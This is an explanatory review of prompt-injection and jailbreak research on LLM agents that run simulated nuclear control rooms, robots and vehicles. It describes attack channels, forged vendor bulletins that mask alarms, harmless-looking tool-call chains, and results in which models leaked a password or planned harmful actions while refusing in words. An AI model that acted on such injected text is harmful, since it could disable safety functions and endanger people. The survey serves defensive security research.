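# Prompt injection and jailbreak attacks on LLM agents in safety-critical simulations

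## Operator agents, their attackers and the use of simulation

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two ways of getting a large language model (LLM) to do something that the people who deployed it did not want. In both, an attacker writes text that, once it is part of the model's input, leads to output that serves the attacker. An attack on a model that only answers questions produces a bad answer, but an attack can cause physical harm if software turns the model's output into commands for a valve, a robot arm or an infusion pump. Measuring how often that happens in a working plant would be dangerous, so researchers attack LLMs that control simulated plants, robots, vehicles and clinics.

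The research is somewhat ahead of practice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, covers the computers that control physical processes such as water treatment or road traffic. The agencies describe LLMs as typically used in the business networks of such sites, some way from the controllers, and add that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. But *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a test of LLMs in a simulated nuclear control room, points to a growing number of proposals to use LLM agents as supervisors in process plants and energy systems.

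### How an operator agent works

An operator agent is an LLM that reads the state of a system and issues actions to run it. The LLM itself only takes in text (sometimes images) and returns text, and the rest of the agent is ordinary software.

For an agent that runs a pumping station, for example, the developer first writes a system prompt, a standing block of text that sets out the agent's job, its rules and the commands it may give. The surrounding software then collects the latest readings (tank level, pressure, active alarms), adds any incoming messages and some record of earlier steps, and passes all of this to the model. Part of the model's reply is a command in a fixed format, such as "start pump 2" or "set valve 4 to 30%". The software recognises the format and carries out the command. In some designs, a guardrail, which is a check outside the agent, must approve the command first.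 The station's state changes, new readings come in, and the cycle starts again.

The fixed format is fairly recent. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the growth of LLM agents to structured function calling, which arrived in 2023 and let models call other programs in a consistent, machine-readable form. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) splits the cycle into eight stages, from perception to reflection, and finds that most published attacks target the stages where the agent reasons and picks an action.

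They also grade agents by authority, from systems that only recommend to systems that plan and act with little or no human involvement. An assistant and an autonomous agent can run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action. Knowing which model an agent runs on is therefore not enough to tell how much an attacker could gain by fooling it.

### Injection, jailbreak and a forged notice

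Prompt injection is text from an attacker that an agent reads as input and follows as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker puts the text in the agent's message or task, and indirect when the text is in something the agent reads while working, such as a document, a sensor reading or a road sign. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its training or its rules tell it to refuse. Usage varies. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced indirect injection, also uses "prompt injection" for the tricks by which users get round a chatbot's content restrictions, which many other authors would call jailbreaks.

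Jailbreaks and prompt injections are fairly easy to tell apart in a chatbot. A user jailbreaks the model by persuading it to write forbidden text. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives a typical example of prompt injection, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV that causes the recruiter's model to approve the applicant. This output isn't forbidden, because approving applicants is the model's job.

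Now suppose that the pumping-station agent reads a shared maintenance inbox. An unauthorized person posts a notice there, in the name of the pump's manufacturer, that pump 2 is due for inspection and should be off by two o'clock. The agent stops pump 2. This is an indirect injection because the text came in through a document. Whether it is also a jailbreak depends on the agent's rules and on whether pump 1 is running, neither of which appears in the notice. If the rules let the agent stop a pump for routine maintenance, it has taken a permitted action for the wrong person, which is not a jailbreak. If pump 1 is out of service and the rules forbid stopping pump 2 in that case, the same notice has led the agent to break a safety rule, so the attack is also a jailbreak.

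Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, handle this by separating the attacker's method of entry from the attacker's aim. They count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets around an explicit safety policy of the model or the agent, and exclude injections that only redirect a permitted task. The rule is workable and fits the example, but it oddly implies that an agent with hardly any written rules is hard to jailbreak, even if an attacker can easily use it to wreck the pumps. Scoring what happens to the plant, as Lee and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

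### Instructions, data and the limits of refusal

The agent follows the forged notice because an LLM doesn't enforce a distinction between commands and data. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, including the system prompt, the tank level and the notice. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Older software has largely solved that problem because database engines handle commands and data differently, so programmers can write queries that never treat a visitor's text as a command. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure in LLM agents "instruction boundary collapse". The software combines sources with very different authority into one context, and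 the model can't reliably tell which of them had the right to give orders.

Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, marking outside content as data, and screening for known kinds of attack. David C argues that these measures all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that LLMs don't make internally, and concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection mostly has. David C therefore advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can manipulate it into using, and limiting those privileges with ordinary software. The argument is based on how LLMs process text and does not prove that training could never make the error rate very small, but a plant operator would need to know how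 small, and against which attackers.

Even with a perfect boundary, the forger could drop the request and falsely report that pump 2 is overheating. The agent would then have no instruction to ignore, and stopping the pump would be the right response to the evidence it has. Xu and colleagues treat this as a separate weakness, a failure to verify observations. Human operators share it, although they can inspect the pump in person. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses.

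Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training may also fail to stop the agent if the model learned to refuse from the wording of requests. In a chat, the wording usually shows the harm, but the same plant command can be harmless or dangerous depending on the situation. Closing valve 4, for example, is harmless on most days and dangerous on a few. In NRT-Bench, a fixed table, not the model, assigns a minor adjustment to a safety system authority level 2 when the plant is running normally and level 4 in an emergency.

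That last step is an inference about what the training covers, and the measurements come from a related case. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) gave tool-using agents malicious tasks with several steps. Standard chat jailbreaks also worked on the agents, and forcing a model to call a tool lowered refusals for most models. Under one attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 16% of the requests and scored 81.9% on the rest, compared with 82% on harmless tasks, so the jailbreak barely reduced its skill. Shahriar and colleagues cite several studies in which building a model into an agent made it significantly more vulnerable, and conclude that safety training does not reliably carry over once a model has tools, memory and autonomy.

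Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its contemporaries are now old models. Mia and colleagues report that newer ones resist plain harmful requests much better but remain vulnerable to crafted attacks. They also found unsafe planning, memory and tool use even when the final reply looked safe, though they tested only two small models and the largest may behave differently. The tasks in *AgentHarm* were also openly malicious, and an instruction to operate a valve at the wrong time should be harder to recognise as harmful.

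### From web pages to control rooms

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker needs no access to the model. They planted instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, tested this on systems including Bing's GPT-4 chat, and could influence which other programs an application called and how. In 2024 researchers turned to agents that take actions. *AgentHarm* tested agents with tools, and other researchers jailbroke robots controlled by LLMs. AgentDojo, which Lee and colleagues name as their closest predecessor, scored injections by checking the state of the agent's environment instead of using another LLM as a judge. NRT-Bench followed in June 2026 with a team of five LLM operators running one simulated plant.

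### What a simulation can stand in for

Researchers use simulation partly for safety. Lee and colleagues run their simulated control room in a sealed container with no outgoing internet connection, so that attack code stays inside. Simulation also makes attacks easier to measure. Every test needs a harm signal, a rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. Because the simulator holds the plant's state, it can check directly whether, say, core cooling has failed, and nobody has to judge whether a piece of text sounds dangerous. Researchers can also reset the plant, send the same messages to a different model, and trace a failure through the logs to the message that caused it. Very little of this is possible in a real control room. CISA similarly advises operators to test any AI system first on simple, low-fidelity infrastructure where each round is quick, then on realistic equipment outside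 production, with real hardware in the loop, and only then on the live site.

"Simulation" covers some very different set-ups, however, and the differences decide what a result can support.

A textual state model keeps a list of named quantities and updates them by simple rules. NRT-Bench tracks 14 of them, including coolant flow and containment pressure, and each alarm watches a single variable. Such a model is fast and easy to repeat. It can show that an attacker manoeuvred a team of agents into a bad sequence of actions, but not that a real reactor would have responded as the rules dictate. Lee and colleagues accept this limit. They present their results as evidence about how well a team of agents withstands attack and make no claim about reactor physics.

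A physics or robot simulator computes motion and contact, and often produces the camera images that the agent receives. Harm in such a simulator can be a collision or a drone flying outside its permitted area. Timing also matters, because an agent that needs four seconds to answer may drive into a wall even without an attack. It remains uncertain how closely the simulated scene and physics match real ones.

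In some studies, researchers write a set of cases instead of using a simulated environment. The model reads each case, often with the attack already in it, and returns a decision, which a fixed rule, a person or another LLM then grades. Cases take little effort to write, so a study can include many. But the test ends with the model's decision, so no alarm or objection from a colleague can prompt the agent to reverse course, and a bad decision gets the same grade whether or not the plant would have tolerated it. Success rates on written cases therefore measure something different from success rates in a running simulator.

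### Reading an attack success rate

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of sessions or trials in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. A session is one bounded series of attacker turns against one defender model, the LLM behind the agent under attack. The unit needs checking each time because it changes the rate. If an attacker sends ten messages and only the tenth works, the ASR is 100% by session and 10% by message.

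What the attacker could see also matters, and papers label this differently, so a "white-box" attacker in one paper can be much weaker than in another. In Shahriar and colleagues' definitions, a black-box attacker can only send input and watch the output, while a white-box attacker has the model's weights or its gradients, which show how a change in input would change the output. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and knows something extra, such as the system prompt. Lee and colleagues instead use "black-box" for an attacker who gets a short, censored summary after each turn, and "white-box" for one who sees the full change in the plant's state, the guardrails' reasons and the operators' internal messages, but never the model's weights.

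Then there is chance. Suppose that 3 of 20 sessions succeed, an ASR of 15%. Another 20 sessions against the same agent could easily produce one success or six. A 95% interval gives a range around the measured rate, by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Lee and colleagues use the Wilson method, which suits small samples. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of sessions and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

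(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 in 20 this gives roughly 5% to 36%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z·√(p(1−p)/n), would put the lower end below zero, which is impossible for a rate. More sessions narrow the interval, so 60 successes in 400, also a rate of 15%, give about 12% to 19%. No successes in 20 sessions is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. If attacks on a second model succeeded in 6 of 20 sessions, its interval would be about 15% to 52%, which overlaps the first model's so much that the ranking of the two could be due to chance.

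The interval accounts only for chance variation in which sessions were sampled. It assumes that the sessions are independent, but ten variations on one trick provide less information than ten different tricks. It does not account for the attacker's skill or how closely the simulator resembles a plant. Even if the success rate per session is low, an attacker who can try repeatedly may be likely to succeed eventually. At 15% per session, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

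## The attack families used against simulated operators

Mia and colleagues distinguish the attacker's way in from the attacker's aim. For attacks on operator agents, it also helps to ask what persuades the agent to act on the text. Lists of attacks often mix these three categories. For example, the LLM that wrote the attacks for NRT-Bench chose from a catalogue that includes supply-chain forgery (a way in), urgency (a means of persuasion) and alarm masking (an aim), so one message could fit all three.

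In a hypothetical case, a team of LLM agents in a nuclear control room receives a bulletin that an attacker has forged in the name of the manufacturer of the plant's pressure sensors. According to the bulletin, one batch of sensors reads too low, and operators should disregard low-pressure alarms until a technician has replaced the batch. The sensors are actually working correctly.

### Where the text enters

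The five operator agents in NRT-Bench talk to each other over an internal message system that the attacker can't write to. The attacker's text reaches them through four channels, each of which stands for an attacker with a different foothold:

- The outsider sends what any plant receives from outside, such as regulatory notices, public enquiries and requests for external work.
- The impersonated insider writes as a member of the plant's management or maintenance staff.
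- The compromised supplier sends vendor advisories or drafts of revised procedures.
- The compromised auxiliary agent is a further AI agent, outside the team of five, whose output the operators may consult.

Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who have physical access, genuine credentials or direct use of the controls, so the channels cover only attacks made through text. Every message carries a signature field, which one of the optional guardrails checks against a list of signatures accepted on that channel. A valid signature shows only who sent a message, not whether it is true. The attacker starts without a valid signature for any channel. This is realistic for an outsider who poses as a manager, but it arguably makes the other two attackers too weak. Someone who had broken into a vendor's systems could probably sign bulletins with the vendor's key, and a compromised auxiliary agent would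 already have whatever credentials the plant gave it.

The sensor bulletin would arrive through the supplier channel. The attacker could also forward the same text while posing as a maintenance manager, or insert it into the documents the auxiliary agent uses to answer questions. The aim would be the same, but the plant would need a different check to catch each version.

The point where injected text enters also determines which parts of an agent read it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tests attacks on simulated kitchen robots that share three LLM modules, one to plan, one to choose each robot's next action and one to check whether the robots have finished a subtask. Text added to the task description reached all three modules, but text added to a robot's observations reached only the one that chooses actions, and the planner went on producing legitimate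 subtasks. Readers can easily miss this difference if a study reports only that an injection was "direct" or "indirect".

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn industrial documents such as supplier datasheets, inspection notes and maintenance logs into structured records. Injections succeeded in 73.2% of trials when placed at the end of the prompt and in 57.0% when hidden in the source document. This suggests that keeping outsiders away from the prompt would prevent only a minority of successful injections.

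Attackers can also exploit an agent's memory. Mia and colleagues describe attacks in which an agent stores the attacker's text during one task and retrieves it during a later one, perhaps long after the attacker has gone. NRT-Bench has no separate channel for memory attacks, and all of its attacks take place within sessions of at most ten turns.

### Signs, notes and logs

Many robots and vehicles now use models that take images as well as text, so a printed note in front of a camera can become part of the model's input. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put a paper note on a table below a row of coloured baskets. They photographed the table from above and asked three models which item a robot arm should pick up and which basket it should go in. The models saw only still photographs, so the experiment tested the plan but not the arm's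 movements. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs against agents for emergency drone landing, driving and tracking objects from the air, and against a real robotic vehicle. They searched systematically for effective wordings and had another model generate the final text.

Nagaraja and colleagues also wanted to simulate printed notices, but the software they attacked can't read text in a scene, so they added the words directly to the robot's list of observations. Because this avoids the misreadings a camera would introduce, they treat their success rates as an upper bound.

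An attacker's text can reach an LLM agent through logs as well as through a camera. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) concerns agents that help security staff read computer logs. An attacker may be able to insert words into such a log by doing something that the system records. According to the paper, commercial models now resist direct injection patterns fairly well, and one of its classes of attack imitates a familiar structure instead. Plant records could offer a similar opening if they keep free text, such as a technician's comment, next to the readings.

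An agent can't stay safe by ignoring every instruction in its surroundings, because some of those instructions are helpful. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) show this in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* with three driving scenes that contain the same sign to turn right. In one, the sign leads the car around a roadblock, which an agent that ignores all signs would hit. In another, the sign belongs to a car park and has nothing to do with the route. In the last, an attacker has put up the sign so that an agent that obeys it drives off a cliff. Nothing in the image shows who put the sign there. Chang and colleagues call this problem "trust boundary confusion", and define a sign as helpful or misleading by what happens if the agent follows it, because the wording doesn't show which it is.

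Vendor bulletins raise the same difficulty. Sensors sometimes leave the factory with faults, so operators who ignored every bulletin would run a less safe plant.

### What persuades the agent

Lee and colleagues sort their attacks into four families. Each exploits an assumption that is usually reasonable. Control rooms with human operators have also had to guard against most of these assumptions.

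In authority spoofing, the attacker poses as a manager, a regulator, a vendor or some other authority. The attack works only if the agent assumes both that the message comes from the person it names and that this person may give the order. Real control rooms are strict about the second assumption. In the US, an optional newer set of reactor rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, forbids a plant's licensee to let anyone but a licensed operator work the controls, with limited exceptions. This applies even to a genuine plant manager without a licence, so proving that a message came from the manager isn't enough. NRT-Bench has a guardrail for each assumption: the signature check verifies the sender's identity, and a policy gate compares the sender's role with the level of the action.

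Urgency injection uses time pressure to get the agent to skip its checks. It exploits the assumption that waiting is more dangerous than acting. During an accident that is sometimes true, and an agent trained to distrust all urgent messages would be a poor operator. US rules allow a plant to depart from the conditions of its licence in a real emergency, but a licensed senior operator or someone in a higher position must approve the departure, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. This rule gives an attacker a reason to combine urgency with authority, because a forged message from a senior executive during an accident imitates something the rule allows. The matching guardrail in NRT-Bench requires disclosure when someone escalates a matter as urgent.

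In gradual escalation, the attacker uses several turns of harmless messages to build context and trust before making the harmful request. The agent errs by assuming that a small step from an accepted position must be acceptable, or that a correspondent who has been right so far will be right again. Fixed limits are a good defence. A limit on coolant pressure, for example, stays the same however small each adjustment is. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the conduct of operations includes keeping a plant within its established operational limits and conditions.

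A second person who watches the plant instead of the conversation also helps. In samsinn-wikis' *Control-room Conduct of Operations*, an unofficial summary of control-room practice, a technical advisor monitors the critical safety functions while the operators carry out an emergency procedure. The safety advisor in NRT-Bench has a similar job, but it is also an LLM, so an attacker may be able to persuade it too.

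In knowledge-driven extraction, an attacker tries to extract hidden information about the system, such as the operators' standing instructions, or uses such information in an attack. The agent may assume that a question is harmless because it requests no action, or that anyone who knows internal details must be an insider. The control-room rules above don't directly address this kind of attack. A real plant would have to rely mainly on limiting who may see which documents. None of the ten optional guardrails in NRT-Bench appears to target knowledge-driven extraction.

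The harm signal is a poor measure of extraction attacks. NRT-Bench counts a session as successful only if the plant loses a critical safety function, so an attacker who obtains the full instructions and does nothing with them has failed. A low success rate would show that extraction seldom led to such a loss within the session, but the instructions may still have leaked.

### Five framings for the same order

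Nagaraja and colleagues varied the persuasion more systematically. They kept to a small set of harmful goals and wrote the injected text in five framings:

- A plain instruction is a bare order with no reason or claimed source. It serves as the baseline.
- The authority framing imitates a system-level message that cancels the current task.
- False context presents the harmful act as a sensible response to an invented situation, such as contamination of the objects that the attacker wants broken.
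- A corrupted task gives the robot a false reason to do its own job differently, for example because an appliance that it needs has supposedly broken down.
- The command format imitates the action commands that the agent itself produces.

The command format makes sense because an attack on a robot has to produce something the robot can execute. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, report that ordinary chatbot jailbreaks often fail on robots because the model complies with the request but produces a plan that contains logical errors or calls functions that don't exist. An attacker who supplies commands in the right format removes that obstacle. Nagaraja and colleagues took their commands from public documentation, so the framing requires no inside access.

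Samarakoon and colleagues sort their paper notes into four categories. Indirect signage looks like an ordinary label in the workspace. Task redefinition replaces the sorting rule. Authority impersonation works as in the other two studies, and conflict injection contradicts the operator's command. The categories in the three studies correspond roughly as follows.

| What the text relies on | Lee and colleagues | Nagaraja and colleagues | Samarakoon and colleagues |
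|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction alone | no separate family | plain instruction | conflict injection |
| A claimed right to give orders | authority spoofing | authority | authority impersonation |
| A false fact about the situation | no separate family | false context | indirect signage |
| A change to the task or its rules | no separate family | corrupted task | task redefinition |
| The look of a valid command | no separate family | command format | no separate category |
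| Time pressure | urgency injection | no separate framing | no separate category |
| Trust built up over turns | gradual escalation | none | none |
| Hidden knowledge of the system | knowledge-driven extraction | none | none |

Claimed authority is the only attack family with its own category in all three studies, but the contents of that category differ. Samarakoon and colleagues classify as authority a note that reports one of the baskets as out of service, although it contains no order and works mainly as a false fact. In the kitchen study, the authority framing and the command format both also use urgent wording. Success rates for "authority" therefore can't be compared directly across studies.

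The two robot studies have nothing like gradual escalation, because their attackers don't respond to what the robot does. More surprisingly, Lee and colleagues' nuclear study has no attack family for false facts, although vendor advisories seem ideal for delivering them.

In the tests by Samarakoon and colleagues, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, so the models had evidently read the notes and treated them as relevant to the task. However, that figure comes from a keyword search of the reasoning, and the reasons a model states may not be what determined its answer.

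A more detailed order from the robot's operator didn't help either. When the command spelled out the full sorting rule instead of just naming a basket, the attack's success rate rose from 19.2% to 31.8% for GPT-4o and from 21.3% to 41.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Perhaps a stated rule gives the attacker something to rewrite through the note. Qwen3-VL-32B was much more resistant, at 5.2% and 7.0%. None of the three is a current frontier model, so the rates may well have changed. The effect is still worth testing again because developers might expect more explicit instructions to make an agent safer.

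Under Lee and colleagues' scheme, the false sensor bulletin is authority spoofing because their definition includes vendors. But a sensor manufacturer has no right to command a control room. Operators would believe the bulletin because the manufacturer should know about faults in its own product, so the attack relies mostly on the false claim. The attacker could change the attack's family without changing its channel or aim. Adding a deadline would also make the bulletin urgency injection, and sending two accurate, harmless bulletins first would make it the last step of a gradual escalation.

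There is some evidence that injecting false facts works more often than injecting commands. Watson and colleagues compared five types of injection across six paperwork tasks. Overrides, which order the model to disregard its instructions, succeeded in 36% to 58% of trials, depending on the task. Falsified information succeeded in 74% to 97%, with the highest rate for maintenance work orders. The most resistant model, one of Anthropic's Claude models, followed none of the overrides but 45% of the falsifications. Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsification looks like ordinary work, because people often tell a model to correct a wrong detail.

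The models in these tests were preparing documents and didn't run anything. They also had little data to check a false value against, whereas a control-room agent could compare a suspect pressure sensor with temperatures and coolant levels. The rates therefore don't reliably predict how operator agents would behave. The contrast between overrides and falsifications is more likely to carry over because it appeared in all six tasks. It suggests that an agent's resistance to crude override attempts is weak evidence of how it would handle the bulletin.

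### What the attacker wants done

The attacker's final aim in NRT-Bench is always the loss of a critical safety function. Lee and colleagues also give each session a sub-goal, which the attacker tries to achieve along the way. Many sub-goals refer to the benchmark's scale of authority levels, which runs from 1 (monitoring) to 5 (overriding a veto by the safety advisor). A few actions are off the scale because the simulator forbids them to everyone.

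One kind of sub-goal is a high-impact action, which is any action rated level 3 or above. A major adjustment to a safety system is level 3 during normal plant operation, and starting one of the emergency safety systems is always level 4. High-impact actions need approval from a rule-based console that stands in for a human supervisor. Because a fixed table sets the level, describing a major change as routine does not lower it. The attacker has to get the operators to choose the action and then obtain approval for it.

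Other attackers try to get an alarm suppressed. Twelve alarms, including those for a reactor trip, high radiation and a fire in the control room, can never be suppressed. Operators may suppress the rest only with documented approval, and only while the quantity the alarm monitors is outside its emergency range.

Two kinds of sub-goal involve written procedures. In the first, an attacker may try to get a high-impact action carried out without a supporting procedure. The benchmark counters this with a guardrail that requires a citation. In the second, the attacker may get the operators to cite a genuine emergency procedure in a situation it wasn't written for. The second is subtler because a guardrail that only checks for a citation would find one. In the human control room that samsinn-wikis describes, the senior operator authorises the crew to enter, branch within or leave a procedure, so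 someone has to judge whether it fits.

The remaining kind of attack misleads the reviewers. The attacker may try to persuade the team to override the safety advisor, or try to get an action past the approval console. The console follows fixed rules, so flattery and alarm don't affect it, and the attacker's best option is probably to get an operator agent to submit a request worded to satisfy those rules.

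The sub-goals do not fit this grouping neatly, because some combine an aim with a means of persuasion or a channel. In one, the attacker obtains a high-impact action by posing as the plant manager, and in another, the attacker does so through the auxiliary agent. "Gradual escalation" names both a family and a sub-goal. A difference in success rates between two sub-goals may therefore come from the attacker's channel or claims rather than from the action itself.

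The robot studies give the attacker simpler goals, which are easier to separate from the wording of the attack. In one of the two goals Nagaraja and colleagues used, the robot was to break a mug and an egg. It might need either object for its own task, so the attack could also make that task impossible to finish. In the other, the robot was to pick up a knife, open a microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. These four steps depend on each other, and the goal tests whether the robot keeps pursuing an injected goal over several rounds of decisions. Huang and colleagues note that a model controlling a robot may refuse a command in words and still produce the plan for carrying it out, so an evaluation that scored only the words would record a refusal.

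The sensor bulletin is meant to make operators disbelieve an alarm. NRT-Bench can block a command to suppress the alarm, but operators who simply disbelieve it issue no such command. If coolant is leaking when the bulletin arrives, the pressure really is falling, and operators who trust the bulletin may delay injecting water the reactor needs. If there is no leak, the bulletin can still fool the operators, but the plant is unaffected and NRT-Bench would record a failed attack.

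## Multi-turn attackers and tests of what extra turns add

An attacker whose forged sensor bulletin fails can try again. The operators' reply may show why they ignored it, and the attacker can address that objection in the next message. NRT-Bench allows this with sessions of up to ten turns. But ten turns also give the attacker ten tries, and one may succeed by luck, so a higher success rate over a longer session doesn't show that the attacker learned from the replies.

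Some well-known figures on multi-turn attacks reflect more than the number of turns. *M2S* (2025) contrasts human attackers, who succeeded on over 70% of a standard set of harmful requests by working over several turns, with automated single-turn attacks, whose success rates against strong defences stayed in single digits. Besides having more turns, the humans used their own judgement and spent a great deal of expert time on each attack.

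### The attacker's loop

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, describe all of them with one loop. The attacker starts with a goal and sends a payload. The defender replies, a judge checks whether the attacker has reached the goal, and the attacker adds the exchange to its history before choosing the next payload. The loop ends at the first success or when the turns run out. In simplified form, for turn t:

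payload(t) = attacker(goal, attacker's history up to turn t − 1)

reply(t) = defender(payload(t), defender's history up to turn t − 1)

The attacker's history and the model's need not match. An attacker who closes a chat window and opens a new one still remembers the first conversation, but the model usually doesn't. Researchers use "multi-turn" for at least three arrangements, which differ in what the attacker and the model each remember.

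| Arrangement | Attacker's history | Defender's history | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation in one conversation | kept | kept | Crescendo |
| Refinement over fresh attempts | kept | empty each time | PAIR, TAP |
| Plain retrying | unused | kept or empty | the same request, sent again |

In Crescendo (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), the attacker begins with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the harmful request within a single conversation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model may have accepted part of the attacker's framing by the time the harmful request arrives. The "gradual escalation" family in NRT-Bench works on the same principle.

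In PAIR (2023), an attacker LLM writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt. TAP, which appeared a few months later, explores a tree of candidate prompts and drops the unpromising branches. In both methods, the target needs no memory, and the result is one message that works by itself. PAIR and TAP are therefore arguably ways to find a single-turn attack, even though the search takes many turns.

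Retrying the same message can work even though the attacker learns nothing from the failed attempts, because LLM outputs are normally partly random.

The arrangement also determines what a guardrail would have to watch. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues point out that a check on single messages can miss an escalation that is obvious from the whole conversation. Even a check on whole conversations can miss an attacker who spreads the attempts over many of them. A plant would need to keep rejected messages from all its channels and look for connections between them.

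### Harmless steps that combine into harm

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes sequential tool attack chaining, an attack that suits agents better than chatbots. It chains tool calls, which are actions the agent takes through other software. In the paper's example, an agent compresses an important document into an archive, then deletes the original as a duplicate, and later clears out all archives to free disk space. Each request is ordinary, but together they destroy the document. The requests in Crescendo become more harmful, whereas the last request in STAC can look as innocent as the first because the harm depends on what the earlier actions did to the system.

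The pumping station is vulnerable to the same trick. An attacker could first get pump 1 taken out of service for maintenance and then report that pump 2 is due for inspection. Under a fixed table of authority levels like the one in NRT-Bench, stopping pump 2 would count as routine unless the loss of pump 1 had already changed the plant's mode. A rule that at least one pump must always run would prevent the harm regardless of the order of the requests.

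Li, He and colleagues used three LLMs to build their test cases. The first planned a chain of two to six tool calls, of which only the last was harmful. The second ran the chain in a simulated software environment to check that it worked, and the third wrote innocent-looking messages that could have led to the early calls. The agent under attack received these early steps as a ready-made history, so it had no chance to refuse them. A live attacker then had up to three turns to obtain the final call.

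Across 483 cases and eight agent models, the attacker reached the goal in 80.0% of cases by the first live turn and in 91.2% by the third, according to an LLM judge. In a comparison on 390 of the cases, the full method succeeded in 95.1%. A single message with the same final goal succeeded in 72.8%, so one plausible request was enough in most cases. The prepared history probably explains only part of the 22-point gap, because the single message had only one try.

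The extra turns had a much larger effect on how well a defence appeared to work. Li, He and colleagues instructed an agent running on GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call in light of the whole conversation. This lowered the attacker's success rate on the first live turn from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third turn, the rate had risen to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% for the undefended agent. The measured reduction therefore shrank from 29 percentage points after one turn to 7 after three.

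### Fifteen rounds against three defenders

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, ran a larger test of refinement over fresh attempts. Each session, which they call a battle, lasts up to 15 rounds and stops at the first success. The attacker is an LLM that sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The defender starts every round with no memory of earlier rounds.

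The 21 scenarios are office and consumer tasks with structured output. The defender might assess a vendor, review a conference paper or draft replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls one part of what it reads, such as one answer in the vendor's questionnaire. A program then checks the output, for example whether the vendor scored at least 70. The defender has no tools and there is no simulated plant, so the output has no further effect. In the scenario closest to physical harm, a home-automation assistant wrongly listed an action such as unlocking a door in 2 of 45 battles.

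Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender. Five battles for every scenario and pairing made 945 in total, or 315 per defender. By scoring the same battles at earlier cut-offs, Jain and colleagues obtained the success rate for shorter attacks:

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
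| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All three models would have appeared almost immune in a one-round test. The rates were still rising at round 15, so the values in the last row are not upper limits.

In a conference abstract of the same study, Jain and colleagues give a higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. The difference amounts to 13 battles, which is also the number that ended early on an event that doesn't meet the full paper's success rule. The table uses the stricter figures.

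The scoring rule also affects the ranking. The main rule mostly checks particular fields of the output. A broader rule, which searches the whole output for forbidden content, raises the total from 108 successes to 152 and reverses the order of the top two, putting Opus (15.2%) ahead of GPT-5.4 (10.8%). Under the main rule, the gap between them could easily have been due to chance. Neither rule needs an LLM judge, but someone still had to decide what counts as a success. For example, in one scenario the defender fails if it approves a piece of vulnerable code, and the main rule counts the approval as a failure even if the attacker has repaired the code first.

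The choice of attacker mattered about as much as the choice of defender. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini 38 and GPT-5.4 17. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker model may refuse to write certain attacks, which can partly explain a low success rate. They also report that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. However, that took three times as many battles, and if the best attacker had kept up its success rate over the same number, it would have found more than the three did together.

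### Different weaknesses behind similar rates

Results varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In one scenario, the defender is a coding assistant whose input contains a previous user's password. Opus revealed the password in 9 of 15 battles, and the other two models each did so in 1 of 15. In another, the defender recommends whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal. Gemini recommended accepting a paper it should have rejected in 8 of 15 battles, and the other two models never did.

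Jain and colleagues picked out these contrasts after seeing the results, which makes chance findings more likely, so they ran new battles. Opus leaked the password in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 of 60 and Gemini in 3 of 60. Gemini wrongly accepted the paper in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in 1 of 60 and Opus in none. The pattern also held in a further study with Opus as the only attacker.

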